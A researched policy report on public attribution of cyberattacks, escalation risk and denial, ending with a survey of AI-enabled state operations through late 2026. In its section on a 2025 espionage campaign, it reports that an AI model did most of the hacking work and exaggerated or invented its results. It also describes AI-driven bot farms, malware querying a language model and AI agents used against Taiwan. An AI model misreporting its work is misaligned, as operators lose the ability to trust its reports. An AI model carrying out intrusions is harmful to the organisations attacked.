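| Sony, North Korea, 2014 | No | Sanctions | None confirmed |
| Democratic National Committee, Russia, 2016 | No, only private warnings | Expulsions and sanctions | Yes: new sanctions and staff cuts in 2017 |
| NotPetya, Russia, 2018 | No | Sanctions | No; criminal charges in 2020 |
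| SolarWinds, Russia, 2021 | No, only a vague promise to respond | Expulsions and sanctions | No; Russia expelled the same number |
| Microsoft Exchange, China, 2021 | No | Joint statement and criminal charges | No |
| Albanian government, Iran, 2022 | No | Break in diplomatic relations | Yes: a second cyberattack, probably by Iran |
| Salt Typhoon, China, 2024 | No | Sanctions on a company | No; the United States reportedly shelved harsher sanctions |
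| Czech foreign ministry, China, 2025 | No | Summons to the ambassador | No |

As the second column shows, none of these leaders had publicly threatened a specific response in advance, so the cases are limited evidence about audience costs. They are better evidence about accusations that come with vague promises. Leaders kept such promises by doing little, or let them lapse, without visible political damage.

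### Cases that might cut the other way

Israel came closest to answering a cyberattack with immediate force. On 5 May 2019 its military announced that it had stopped an attempted cyberattack by Hamas and then bombed the building where the hackers worked. But Palestinian militants had fired hundreds of rockets from Gaza that weekend, and Israel was already bombing hundreds of other targets. Israel also announced the accusation and the bombing together, so public anger had no time to build and force a decision. The building would probably have been a target anyway, because it housed enemy forces during a battle.

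In its June 2019 crisis with Iran, the United States accused Iran of physical attacks and responded with a cyber operation. *De-escalation Pathways and Disruptive Technology* (2022) describes how the crisis unfolded. On 5 May the national security adviser, John Bolton, publicly warned Iran that any attack on American interests would meet "unrelenting force". After oil tankers were sabotaged, the United States blamed Iran. On 20 June Iran shot down an American drone worth about $220 million. Trump ordered air strikes, then cancelled them, saying about 150 people would have died. The United States instead launched a cyberattack on a database that Iran used to track shipping and reportedly disabled missile sites. It also added sanctions.

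Bolton's warning is the sort of public threat that all eight accusations lacked, and the government did not carry it out. The chapter argues that doing nothing would have made Trump look weak to his supporters, while a war would have hurt his chances of re-election. The cyber operation gave him a middle option, much as one would expect from Shandler's experiment. However, the chapter offers no direct evidence that fear of voters drove Trump's decision, and he said his reason was that the deaths would have been disproportionate.

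The chapter also reports an experiment in which 400 people, mostly students and military officers, chose responses to a crisis between two fictional nuclear powers. Only 20 initially preferred to escalate. When the rival seemed to have used cyber operations, 48 out of 100 participants without cyber options put together a harsher-than-average response, compared with 29 out of 100 who had them. Without signs of rival hacking, the figures were 41 and 30. Each participant made only one decision, so the experiment can't show whether the calmer choice would have lasted.

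In the real dispute, the calm after the cyber operation lasted about six months. After a rocket killed an American contractor in Iraq in December 2019, the United States bombed an Iranian-backed militia and then killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani. Iran fired missiles at American bases, injuring more than a hundred soldiers. The chapter treats this as a separate crisis, but a sceptic could say that the cyber operation had only delayed a fight. The Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?* concludes that claims about cyber operations as a way out have "severely constrained policy relevance" for crises.

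The war between the United States and Iran that began on 28 February 2026 is the hardest case to separate from hacking, because the two countries had accused each other of cyberattacks for more than a decade. The United States had publicly blamed Iran for attacks on American banks in 2012 and 2013, for tampering with water systems in 2023 and for hacking Trump's campaign in 2024. It responded with criminal charges and sanctions. The war, however, grew out of a dispute over Iran's nuclear programme, its missiles and the armed groups it supported. The United States had already bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025.

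Hackers took part in the war. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that American cyber and space units had moved first, to disrupt Iran's ability to see and communicate. In March hackers wiped devices at Stryker, an American medical technology company, and American officials tied the group that claimed the attack to Iran's intelligence ministry. The war was already nearly two weeks old by then, so that accusation cannot have caused it.

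These events fit Healey and Jervis's argument in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* that the effect of cyber operations depends on the wider relationship between the states. In calm periods, hacking gives governments a way to compete without killing anyone. In an acute crisis, each side is tempted to use its cyber weapons early because they work best by surprise, and a rival may see an intrusion as the start of a war. An accusation of hacking could therefore be much more dangerous in such a crisis than it was in the eight cases, most of which arose when the two governments were not close to fighting.

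### What the datasets show

Valeriano and Jensen's 2019 paper for the Cato Institute counts 272 cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2016. In 89 cases, or about a third, the victim retaliated with its own cyber operation within a year. Of those replies, 54 were low-level, such as defacing websites or briefly overloading them with traffic. Another 25 were American operations against Russian and Chinese hackers who had repeatedly broken into American networks. The other ten were more serious replies by other states, equal to less than 4 per cent of the original operations.

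States tended to respond at the same level of severity as the attack and rarely escalated. Only 11 of the operations produced even a temporary political concession, always alongside other pressure such as sanctions or military threats.

The same researchers later extended the data to 2020. The Modern War Institute article describes 433 incidents, while *Expanding the Dyadic Cyber Incident and Campaign Dataset (DCID)* (Maness, Valeriano and colleagues, 2023) gives 429. Espionage made up 61 per cent, simple disruption 28 per cent, and attempts to damage or destroy systems about 11 per cent. The researchers rated severity from 1 to 10, where 10 means the incident directly caused massive loss of life, and rated none above 6. Concessions fell from 4.5 to 2.8 per cent of incidents as the data grew.

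Case studies have also found little escalation. In the chapter *Patterns of Escalation in Cyberspace* (2023), Erica and Shawn Lonergan traced a decade or more of exchanges between the United States and China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. They chose these rivals because escalation seemed most likely among them. The United States was more willing to use cyber operations against the weaker rivals, Iran and North Korea, but the Lonergans judged that none of the activity amounted to escalation. South Korea has been similarly restrained. Erica Lonergan counts at least four major North Korean cyberattacks on the South, whose officials did little more in response than blame the North or hint that it was responsible.

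None of these figures measures the effect of public blame. Valeriano and Jensen counted replies to hacking whether or not the victim had publicly accused anyone. They also counted only cyber replies, so a government that responded only with sanctions would appear not to have retaliated. A direct test would compare similar attacks that did and did not lead to an official accusation. EuRepoC's *Global Dataset of Cyber Incidents*, which covers 3,416 incidents from 2000 to 2024 and includes political and legal information, might be large enough for this. Even then, the attacks that governments blamed on someone would differ in other ways from those they kept quiet about.

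Healey and Jervis object that counting replies one by one misses a slower kind of escalation. A government may respond to several intrusions together, years later, by building a larger cyber force and using it more freely. The American military had about 25 people in its first joint cyber command in 1998, more than 900 in its successor by 2011, and at least 6,200 in operational units by 2018. Dozens of other countries have set up similar organisations. On this view, each round of attacks is much more serious than the last, even if no single attack draws a violent reply.

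Public blame explains little of the growth in military cyber forces. A Russian intrusion into classified military networks in 2008 was one of the main incidents that led to the creation of US Cyber Command, but the Pentagon did not describe it publicly until 2010, after the command existed. Officials evidently felt enough pressure to act without any demand from voters.

### Why governments blame some attackers and not others

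Governments often have a response ready when they publicly blame a rival, so the attacks they attribute are not a random sample of cyberattacks. Biden announced the SolarWinds accusation and the expulsion of Russian diplomats on the same day, and Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, broke off relations with Iran in the speech in which he blamed it. When a government decides to respond before it makes the accusation, the accusation can't have forced the response and may be part of the punishment.

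Edwards and colleagues model the victim's choice between blaming an attacker and staying silent as a "blame game". An attacker is either vulnerable, meaning that blame would hurt it, or not. The victim gains *g* by blaming a vulnerable attacker. It loses *C* by blaming one that isn't vulnerable, because it reveals its own weakness, fails to follow through on an ultimatum or suffers retaliation. It loses *n* by staying silent, mainly through public criticism. A victim that doesn't know which kind of attacker it faces should accuse only when the probability that the attacker is vulnerable is greater than (*C* − *n*) / (*g* + *C*).

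Suppose, with invented numbers, that *g* is 4, *C* is 6 and *n* is 1. The government should accuse if it thinks the accusation has more than a 50 per cent chance of hurting. If newspapers then find out about the attack and silence becomes more embarrassing, raising *n* to 4, the threshold falls to 20 per cent. Public pressure can therefore push a government into an accusation that will probably achieve nothing. But the model treats blame and punishment as a single move, so it can't show whether a government that has already accused someone would feel forced to do more.

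In the model, governments accuse when they expect to hurt the attacker or when staying silent would be worse for them. They stay silent when blame would be dangerous or humiliating. Edwards and colleagues give an example from outside cyberspace. After Israel destroyed a nuclear facility in Syria, the Syrian government did not at first even acknowledge the attack, because any reply would have risked further escalation. Accusing Israel might have made it very hard for Syria to show restraint. The United States likewise made no formal accusation against China over the theft of 21.5 million people's records from its Office of Personnel Management, so a list of public accusations would leave out both cases.

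In some of the eight cases, governments had less choice about making an accusation because companies or newspapers had named the suspect first. CrowdStrike named Russia in 2016, Microsoft named China in 2021, and newspapers reported Russia's suspected role in SolarWinds and China's in Salt Typhoon. Officials could delay an accusation but could not keep the suspect's identity from the public. Governments still responded with diplomatic and economic measures, which weakens the idea that past accusations avoided escalation only because governments had picked the safe ones.

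A bigger gap in the record is that no attack a government has publicly blamed on a rival has caused mass casualties. In one of the more physical examples, hackers reportedly linked to Iran attacked water controllers in 2023 and left 180 customers without water for two days (Derbyshire, Selck-Paulsson and colleagues, *From Protest to Power Plant*, 2025). Writing in 2022, Lonergan knew of only one death associated even indirectly with a cyberattack, that of a German patient whose treatment was delayed after a ransomware attack on a hospital. A health trust in London has since linked a patient's death to a 2024 ransomware attack. In both cases the suspects were criminals, and neither government accused a rival state of ordering the attack.

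Eight accusations are also too few to rule out a substantial risk of military force. If each had carried a one in ten chance of leading to force, there would still have been a 43 per cent chance that none did. The hundreds of incidents in the datasets make it unlikely that the risk is close to that high for ordinary espionage and disruption, but they include no deadly attacks either. Kreps and Das found much more support for air strikes after deadly cyberattacks, so the datasets lack the cases in which the public would press hardest for force.

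A deadly attack would also test standing threats. NATO's leaders have said that Article 5 applies in cyberspace but, as Lonergan notes, have been ambiguous about which operations would trigger it. Albania's leaders could decline to invoke it after temporarily losing some websites and databases. If an attack killed hundreds of people in a member country, that country's government would find it much harder to argue that Article 5 didn't apply, and once it had named the state responsible, it could no longer claim not to know whom to hold to account.

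## How do accused governments respond?

An accused leader has a domestic audience too, and must explain to his people, and to the officials who could remove him, why a foreign government is blaming him for an attack. Weeks's work suggests that this can matter even to an autocrat. If he admits the operation and ends it, he visibly gives way to a rival, but if he denies it, he can end it without anyone at home knowing that he retreated. Denial also spares him a public commitment he might later have to break.

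Accused governments almost always deny the charge or say nothing. Scholars disagree about what they then do about the operation itself, which is harder to see.

### Stopping or doubling down

Jacob Otto and William Spaniel (2021) argue in *Doubling Down* that exposing a secret operation can lead the accused state to expand it. In their model, a state discovers that a rival is secretly doing something it objects to and must decide whether to reveal it. A rival that cares little about the operation will stop to save face. A more committed rival will expand it, because it had been holding back partly to keep the operation secret.

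Suppose, with invented numbers, that the secret operation does 3 units of damage to the victim and an expanded one would do 9. If the victim stays silent, it loses 3. If it exposes the rival, it loses nothing if the rival stops and 9 if the rival expands the operation. The victim should therefore go public only if it thinks the chance that the rival is resolved enough to expand is less than one in three. A victim that puts the chance at one in four will go public, with a one-in-four chance of ending up worse off than if it had stayed silent. A victim that is sure its rival is resolved will keep the secret, which Otto and Spaniel describe as a form of collusion between the two enemies.

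In the model, states may use a more powerful secret weapon less often than a weaker one. If the secret operation does 6 units of harm to the victim instead of 3, the victim will go public whenever the chance that the rival is resolved is below two in three. Less resolved rivals expect this and don't start the operation.

The model fits some operations better than others. A state that is secretly arming rebels can send more weapons after the operation becomes public. Hackers usually can't expand their operation in a network once its owner has found them, because the owner will change the passwords and repair the software, so they have to start again elsewhere or with different tools. The model fits false social media accounts better, since a state can open thousands more.

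Iran probably attacked Albania's police after Albania blamed it for an earlier attack. This is the best evidence that blame can provoke a rival, although Albania had also broken off relations with Iran. In *Managing U.S.-China Tensions Over Public Cyber Attribution* (Levite, Lu and colleagues, 2022), a joint study by the Carnegie Endowment and the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, the Chinese contributor Xu Manshu argues that blame makes compromise harder and revenge more likely. Xu's examples include North Korean hackers probing American electricity companies in 2017, after the United States had punished North Korea for the Sony attack.

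Xu also suggests that the SolarWinds operation may have been Russia's response to reports in June 2019 that the United States had placed malicious code in the Russian power grid. The SolarWinds hackers made a trial run that October, but the timing is the only evidence of a causal link, and Russian intelligence had other reasons to spy on American agencies. Even if Xu is right, Russia was responding to an American operation rather than to an accusation.

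The best evidence that blame can make a state stop hacking is the agreement that Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced in September 2015. It came after two years of American accusations, criminal charges against five Chinese officers and the threat of sanctions. Each government promised not to steal trade secrets to help its own companies. China denied ever having done so, which meant Xi could make the promise without retreating in public. American officials and security companies then reported a fall in Chinese hacking of American targets, but it later returned to its earlier level.

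Many American analysts partly credit the accusations and threatened sanctions, while Xu emphasises the talks between the two leaders and their envoys. The agreement covered only commercial theft, which China may have been willing to give up, at least for a while, because it mattered less than spying on foreign governments.

Hackers may also stop only long enough to change their methods. Jon Bateman, who wrote the study's chapter on American policy, explains that an exposed unit may have to suspend its work, look for leaks, replace its servers and drop the people whose names are public. This takes time and money but doesn't change what the government wants. The hackers may come back harder to detect, and many American experts think exposure disturbs them less now that it has become routine.

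Fear of exposure may have more effect before an operation begins. *Crisis of Secrecy* (De Buchet, 2025) cites research in which officials knew that phones and the internet could reveal a covert operation and were more cautious about approving one. This is consistent with the deterrent effect in Otto and Spaniel's model, but nobody can count the operations that officials rejected.

### Why governments deny the obvious

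A denial can calm the public in the country that was attacked, even if the evidence contradicts it. In Bloch and McManus's *Denying the Obvious* (2024), 954 Americans read that ships had attacked American oil tankers in the Persian Gulf, sinking two, and that independent observers said the attackers looked like Iranian naval vessels. Half then read that Iran had claimed responsibility, and half that it had denied involvement.

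Respondents rated their support for condemning Iran, imposing sanctions, launching air strikes and going to war, and the researchers combined the answers into a score from 0 to 100. The denial lowered the score by nearly 14 points. Support for air strikes was 22 per cent lower than after an admission, and support for war was 19 per cent lower. When the researchers replaced Iran with Qatar, which has friendlier relations with the United States, the effect on the score was about 50 per cent larger.

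In a third experiment, Iran was again the attacker, but witnesses, satellite images, foreign intelligence and independent journalists all implicated it. The denial had less than a quarter of its original effect, and that effect was not statistically significant. An earlier experiment by other researchers, about an explosion at a NATO base, also found no significant effect from a Russian denial.

Bloch and McManus tested why denials work. In their first experiment, doubt about who was responsible accounted for about 32 per cent of the effect. Respondents also worried less about their country's reputation, which explained a further 22 per cent, and felt less insulted, which explained 10 per cent. So some people believed that Iran was guilty but still found a denied attack less of a challenge than one that Iran boasted about.

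A government deciding how much evidence to publish faces a trade-off. Strong evidence will persuade more of its citizens and allies, but it will also weaken the rival's denial, which had been helping to keep the public calm. A leader who wants to blame a rival without being pushed into retaliating might prefer to leave some room for doubt.

The experiments probably overstate how much a denial helps after a cyberattack, because they compared denying an attack with admitting it, and governments hardly ever admit to hacking. The realistic alternative is silence, which the researchers didn't test. They expect silence to be less calming than a denial because people may take it as a sign of guilt.

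### Demands for proof

Many accused governments go beyond denial and demand evidence. China, Russia and other countries have argued since 2015 that a state must substantiate its accusations. The United States and Britain reply that international law does not oblige them to disclose what they know. Fan Yang, a Chinese legal scholar who contributed to the Carnegie and Shanghai study, proposes that accusers should normally make a "clear and convincing" case, with enough evidence for others to check it.

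Yang argues that poorly supported accusations also harm the accuser. A government may blame a rival to relieve public pressure, but the accusation can stir up more anger and leave the government with fewer choices. This is close to the idea that blame commits a government to escalate, though Yang offers no measurements to support it.

An accuser may also never be able to satisfy the demand for proof. Lu Chuanying, another of the Chinese contributors, concedes that the search for perfect proof is futile and that a government will probably deny a charge against its intelligence service however compelling the evidence. Lu adds that the accused state sometimes denies the operation and quietly ends it. A denial therefore does not necessarily mean that the accusation has failed to stop the operation.

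### How Washington and Beijing see public blame

American officials usually explain public accusations as a way to deter attacks and hold states accountable. Bateman identifies several other purposes, including warning potential victims, bringing allies together, and showing rivals which operations the United States considers unacceptable. Officials also hope that condemning an operation will help establish international norms for how states should behave, because a practice that nobody condemns may come to seem acceptable. A president may also accuse a rival because voters, or victims such as banks, are demanding government action.

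Beijing sees the same accusations as political attacks. According to Levite and colleagues, Chinese officials and scholars believe Washington wants to contain China and undermine its government. They point out that the United States spies on other countries' networks while condemning China for doing the same, and that it would not accept a Chinese proposal for both countries to renounce cyberattacks on each other. American prosecutors also use domestic law to charge Chinese officers with spying, which international law does not clearly forbid.

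American officials have sometimes made the same argument as Beijing. After hackers stole the records of the Office of Personnel Management, James Clapper, then the director of national intelligence, named China as the leading suspect. He also said that "you have to kind of salute the Chinese" and that the United States would have done the same given the chance. The White House called the SolarWinds operation harmful but did not allege that Russia had broken any international rule, so its accusation did little to enforce one.

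Washington's case is stronger on accuracy. Bateman found no case in which the United States had to withdraw a public accusation against a foreign government because it was wrong, although he could not see the secret evidence. Americans also argue that the Chinese government controls its networks tightly enough to know whether an accusation is true. Beijing's complaint about double standards can be fair even when the accusation is accurate, so the two governments often fail to address each other's arguments.

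Lu wrote in early 2022 that China had never publicly attributed a cyberattack to another government, apart from joining the criticism of American surveillance after Edward Snowden's leaks. Chinese participants in the study said this was because China was less able to trace attacks and was reluctant to make claims it could not support. Later that year, China did publicly attribute a cyberattack to another government.

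### China's counter-accusations

In September 2022 Chinese investigators accused the US National Security Agency of hacking Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which does military research. In 2024 they published reports claiming that the United States had invented Volt Typhoon, the Chinese group it had found inside its infrastructure. Journalists later reported that, at a private meeting with Americans that December, Chinese officials came close to admitting the intrusions and linked them to American support for Taiwan.

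The accusations became more personal in 2025. In early April, Chinese technical agencies reported that 63.24 per cent of the attacks they had traced during February's Asian Winter Games in Harbin came from the United States, according to Global Times (2025), a state newspaper. On 15 April the Harbin police put three people they said worked for the NSA on a wanted list and offered a reward for information, as Ali (2025) reports in *China accuses US of cyberattack during Asian Winter Games*. China had also raised its concerns with the United States, according to Chen, Master and Lee (2025) in *China accuses US of launching 'advanced' cyberattacks, names alleged NSA agents*.

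The Harbin case is an early example of a government blaming a rival for an attack that it linked to AI. *Three NSA agents wanted by Harbin Police over cyberattacks* (Cui, 2025), an article in the state-run *China Daily*, describes the police as pursuing suspects over attacks "most likely assisted" by AI. Zhou Hongyi, the founder of 360 Security Technology, which took part in the investigation, went further. He said that AI had clearly written some of the code, and that the attackers had used AI models and agents to create large numbers of "digital hackers" that chose targets and made their own tools.

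If Zhou is right, this was an AI-enabled attack, but the article gives no code or other evidence that an outsider could check. Security companies also have a commercial interest in making threats sound frightening, as Lu complained about Western ones. The figure for attacks from the United States proves little, because the police themselves said that the NSA had bought addresses in various countries and rented servers in Europe and Asia to hide where its attacks came from.

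In June 2025 police in Guangzhou issued warrants for 20 Taiwanese people they accused of hacking for a Taiwanese military cyber command, and offered a reward for each. Taiwan denied the charge. In October China's Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of breaking into the National Time Service Center, which keeps the country's standard time. It said the operation had begun in 2022 with the theft of data from employees' phones. The American embassy responded by accusing China of hacking.

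| Date | Accuser | Accused | Public penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | Technical investigators | NSA | None |
| April 2025 | Harbin police | Three alleged NSA employees | Wanted list and reward |
| June 2025 | Guangzhou police | 20 Taiwanese people | Warrants and rewards |
| October 2025 | Ministry of State Security | NSA | None |

China's methods of public accusation increasingly resemble the American ones it used to criticise. The police name individual American officers, as American prosecutors name Chinese ones, and a security company supports the charge. The evidence is also hard for outsiders to test. The government uses these accusations to tell Chinese citizens that their country is a victim too, and it risks little because the American suspects are unlikely to visit China.

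### How a Chinese leader could back down

A public that has heard for years about American hackers might want its government to do more than publish wanted lists. *Can China Back Down?* (Quek and Johnston, 2018) examines how Chinese leaders could resist this kind of pressure. Its survey experiment, conducted in China in 2015, described a hypothetical conflict between China and Japan and tested five ways leaders might make concessions easier to accept. Leaders could promise economic sanctions instead of force, appeal to China's identity as a peaceful country, point to the economic cost of war, accept mediation by the United Nations, or back down in response to American military threats.

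Approval rose above the baseline for every strategy except the last. The American threats seemed to make the public more hostile, which would make it harder for Chinese leaders to give way. *To War or Not to War* (2025), a study of backing down in Japan, reports that the finding that leaders can reduce the domestic backlash is robust across several studies of real disputes outside the West.

An accused leader has an easier task than the leaders in this experiment, because he can deny that there is anything to back down from. But the result about American threats suggests that if the United States made a military threat along with its accusation, a Chinese leader who wanted to rein in his hackers might look as though he were obeying Washington. Economic sanctions might have a similar effect, but the experiment didn't test foreign sanctions.

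Chinese public opinion may also be more flexible than outsiders assume. China Pulse's *Geopolitics Guides Chinese Public Assessment of Neighbors* (2026) reports that a plurality of Chinese people would support negotiating over claims in the South China Sea if the Philippines reduced its military cooperation with the United States. Hacking probably matters less to most people than these territorial disputes.

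Leaders who stir up public anger may alarm other countries. In *Chinese Nationalism, PRC Resolve, and Crisis Escalation*, experts across the Indo-Pacific considered a crisis in which Beijing issued a public threat, encouraged online outrage and allowed street protests. This made them think China was more likely to use force and less likely to back down, and their policy preferences generally shifted in ways Beijing would not want. A wanted list is a much weaker signal than any of these actions, but a government that followed it with a campaign of public outrage could frighten its rivals into preparing for a fight.

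### Accusations in place of escalation

Exchanging accusations seems to have become a partial substitute for harsher public measures between the United States and China. China's security ministry made its claim about the time centre on 19 October 2025, and Trump and Xi reached their trade truce eleven days later, although each government had told its citizens that the other was attacking them. The Trump administration then reportedly shelved its sanctions over Salt Typhoon.

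The two governments might have shown the same restraint without the accusations, because both wanted the truce. China escalated slightly when it started accusing the United States in public, but its accusations have not grown steadily harsher. Chinese police named individuals in April 2025, while the ministry's October accusation named only the agency. Neither country's accusations have ended the hacking, and either could have retaliated secretly.

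Accusations are less likely to replace escalation when the two governments have little to lose from a worse relationship. Iran had no trade deal with Albania to protect when it probably attacked the police system. China's warrants for Taiwanese suspects are different because Beijing claims Taiwan as its territory and treats the suspects as subject to Chinese law. Suspects who travel to the mainland risk arrest, and the warrants add to a campaign of pressure that includes military exercises around the island.

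## Which AI-enabled attacks have governments blamed on rivals so far?

Governments have officially blamed rivals for AI-enabled attacks about six times since 2024. Four of the accusations were against Russia, one was against China, and one was by China against the United States over the Asian Winter Games. The accusers seized websites, imposed sanctions, summoned an ambassador and issued a wanted list. By 6 December 2026, no government had officially blamed a state for that autumn's AI-enabled intrusions, although unnamed American officials had told a newspaper that China was most likely behind some of them.

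The count of six is approximate because accusers rarely explain how much an attack relied on AI. A stricter reader might exclude one or two cases.

### Influence operations, 2024 and 2025

On 9 July 2024 the US Justice Department announced that it had seized two internet domains and searched 968 accounts on X (formerly Twitter). Russians had used them to run a bot farm, a large set of centrally controlled fake accounts. They had created the accounts with the help of AI tools, and many of the accounts posed as Americans. Prosecutors said that a senior editor at RT, the Russian state broadcaster, had organised the software's development, and that an officer of Russia's security service had led the project with the Kremlin's approval and funding. The department stated this as fact and gave no confidence rating. Canada and the Netherlands joined the United States in publishing a technical warning.

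X suspended the accounts, and the department announced no arrests. In September, American prosecutors charged two RT employees with secretly funding a company that paid American commentators, and the Treasury imposed sanctions on RT executives. Those measures were harsher than seizing two domains, but they were a response to other operations, and officials would probably have taken them anyway with a presidential election two months away.

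The Treasury made the next accusation on 31 December 2024, eight weeks after the election. It imposed sanctions on the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow organisation founded by the nationalist writer Aleksandr Dugin, and on its director. The Treasury said, again without expressing doubt, that the centre worked for Russian military intelligence and had used generative AI to produce false stories for a network of at least 100 websites that imitated news outlets. The sanctions froze any American assets the centre had and barred Americans from doing business with it, which probably had little effect on an organisation of that kind.

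Washington then did less to counter such campaigns. In February 2025 the new attorney general, Pam Bondi, disbanded the FBI's task force on foreign influence. The incoming administration faced no visible pressure to add to the December sanctions, and many of its supporters thought officials had exaggerated Russian interference.

On 12 December 2025, a German foreign ministry spokesman accused Russia of trying to influence the February 2025 parliamentary election through a campaign that researchers call Storm-1516. The campaign had spread deepfake images, artificially generated investigations, sham news sites and invented witnesses. The ministry presented Russia's responsibility as definite and linked the campaign to the Moscow centre that the US Treasury had sanctioned a year earlier. If that link is right, the American sanctions did not stop the centre from operating, as Otto and Spaniel's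 model would predict for a committed rival whose operation is easy to rebuild.

The German government summoned the Russian ambassador and promised countermeasures with its European partners. Russia rejected the charge. Three days later the EU imposed sanctions on 12 people and two organisations over Russian disinformation and cyberattacks. EU members have to agree on such lists, so they had probably settled most of this one before Germany made its accusation. Germany also blamed Russian military hackers in the same announcement for a 2024 cyberattack on its air traffic control company, so the response can't be attributed to the AI-generated material alone.

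### How much opinion such campaigns move

None of these three accusations came with a public estimate of how many votes or opinions the campaign had changed. Experiments on AI persuasion suggest that a covert campaign may change very little.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, ran an experiment with 3,160 people. Over eight weeks, a chatbot covertly argued against each user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. This moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade people.

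Even an effect of 1 percentage point could matter in a close election if the campaign reached every voter, but few campaigns come near that. If a covert campaign reached 50,000 of a country's million voters and changed the minds of one in a hundred, it would win over 500 people, or 0.05 per cent of the electorate.

The experiment probably overstates how persuasive a bot farm would be, because its participants used the chatbot regularly and for their own purposes, whereas a bot farm posts short messages to strangers who may scroll past them. But a campaign can do damage without converting anyone. A false video of spoiled ballots might lead people who already dislike the government to distrust the count, and the experiment didn't measure trust. A state could also run a chatbot that argues openly while hiding who paid for it, which might bring the effect closer to the 21 points.

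A government that accuses a rival of running such a campaign may therefore make voters angry about an attempt that had almost no effect. People who never saw the false stories will also learn of them from the accusation. It is unclear whether voters would be calmer if officials added that the campaign had failed. Tomz and Weeks found that people wanted retaliation for even modest interference when it favoured the other party, which suggests that the attempt itself offends them.

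### Intrusions in 2025

Two of the six accusations concerned intrusions. In one, the Harbin case of April 2025, the police said AI had "most likely" assisted the attacks but expressed no doubt that the NSA was responsible.

The other came from Ukraine in July 2025. Its national cyber response team reported malware that got instructions from a commercial-style language model while running on an infected computer. With moderate confidence, the team attributed it to APT28, a group that Western governments identify as part of Russian military intelligence. The accusation appeared in a technical notice rather than a minister's speech, and Ukraine was already at war with Russia, so it could hardly have added to the pressure to fight.

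A company made the accusation over the best documented AI-enabled intrusion of 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected that September. Hackers used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed that they broke into a handful. It blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it named GTG-1002, and said in a shorter public summary that it had high confidence in this attribution.

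Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the hands-on work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them. Claude also exaggerated its results and sometimes invented them, so the hackers had to check what it reported. The case meets the definition of an AI-enabled attack, and people remained responsible for it.

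Anthropic's report describes in detail how the operation worked but doesn't explain how the company connected it to the Chinese state. Readers have to trust the company, much as the public has to trust an intelligence agency. Anthropic could see how the hackers used its product, which the victims could not, but it had no access to the kind of intercepted messages or informants that governments use to make a political attribution.

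Anthropic closed the accounts, told the victims and shared information with the authorities. No government appears to have publicly repeated its accusation or punished China for the operation. The House Homeland Security Committee asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify. The company published its findings two weeks after Trump and Xi reached their trade truce, so the administration had good reason not to take up the matter. Although Anthropic had accused China publicly, the president came under no visible pressure to act.

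### The summer of 2026

On 10 June 2026, American authorities shut down 13 websites that had posed as consulting firms to recruit people with access to secrets. Roman Rozhavsky, an assistant director of the FBI, said that Chinese intelligence services were using AI-generated content to "trick, recruit, or coerce" current and former holders of security clearances (Washington Times, 2026). The Justice Department (2026) more cautiously described the people behind the websites as suspected Chinese agents.

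This is the only official accusation against China on the list, and it fits the definition least well, because nobody broke into a computer and the aim was to recruit spies rather than sway the public. It is on the list because an FBI official named a government and said AI had helped in the deception. The response was the seizure, which took place before the accusation or at the same time.

Security researchers at Hunt.io also found 13 servers in Hong Kong that June that held stolen source code and the operators' logs, according to SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026). The operators had used Claude and a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek in their intrusions. They had taken employees' data from a Thai government system, broken into an Afghan system for citizens' complaints, and attacked targets in Taiwan and financial firms on three continents.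 The researchers blamed "Chinese actors", a phrase that could cover intelligence officers, contractors or thieves. The attacks on financial firms make theft a reasonable guess for at least part of the campaign.

Taiwan's case is the most revealing of the year because the government said it had identified the source of the attack but did not name it publicly. Its monitors detected the attack in July, and its cybersecurity institute began issuing alerts on 20 July. On 12 August the Israeli company Dream described an AI-driven hacking campaign against an unnamed Asian government, which the *Financial Times* identified as Taiwan's. The next day the Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed that foreign hackers had used AI agents against government agencies.

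*AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* (Focus Taiwan, 2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reports that the attackers compromised at least 85 government accounts and stole more than 2,500 personnel records. They then moved on to Taiwan's nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies. *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (Blanchard and Satter, 2026) reports that Dream traced the activity over four days. Cris Thomas, a researcher interviewed for the article, warned against exaggerating what the agents had done by themselves, since somebody capable had to choose the target and give the orders.

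Dream did not attribute the attack to a particular group. Its researchers noted that the operators' internal messages were in simplified Chinese, which is used in mainland China but not normally in Taiwan, and thought the operators were probably connected to China. The language helps narrow down who the operators were, but it doesn't establish who, if anyone, gave them orders.

The ministry said that it had fully investigated the source and that the attack came from overseas, but it did not mention China. Taiwan is usually willing to accuse China publicly. In January its National Security Bureau accused China of an average of 2.63 million cyberattacks a day in 2025, 6 per cent more than the year before, some of them timed to coincide with military exercises. The evidence in the July case may have pointed to people in China but not to the government, or officials may have seen no gain in another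 accusation or had reasons to keep their findings secret. China's Taiwan Affairs Office did not immediately respond to questions.

The United States still publicly blamed China that month. According to CNA's *China rejects US hacking claims* (2026), American law enforcement disrupted internet domains that it said Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used, and on 27 August Beijing warned Washington against "smearing" China.

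### The autumn of 2026

The European Commission detected an attack on 22 October, confirmed it internally four days later and told the public on 19 November. A spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said that the Commission had taken several applications offline and had since restored most of them. *European Union hit by 'AI-generated' cyber attack* (Cameron, 2026) reports that he called the incident an "AI-generated cybercampaign". He would not say who was behind it or name the AI tool, though Xinhua reported him saying that the tool was publicly available. He had found no sign of a breach affecting the whole staff. He also knew of no ransom demand, which makes ordinary extortion less likely but doesn't rule out other kinds of crime.

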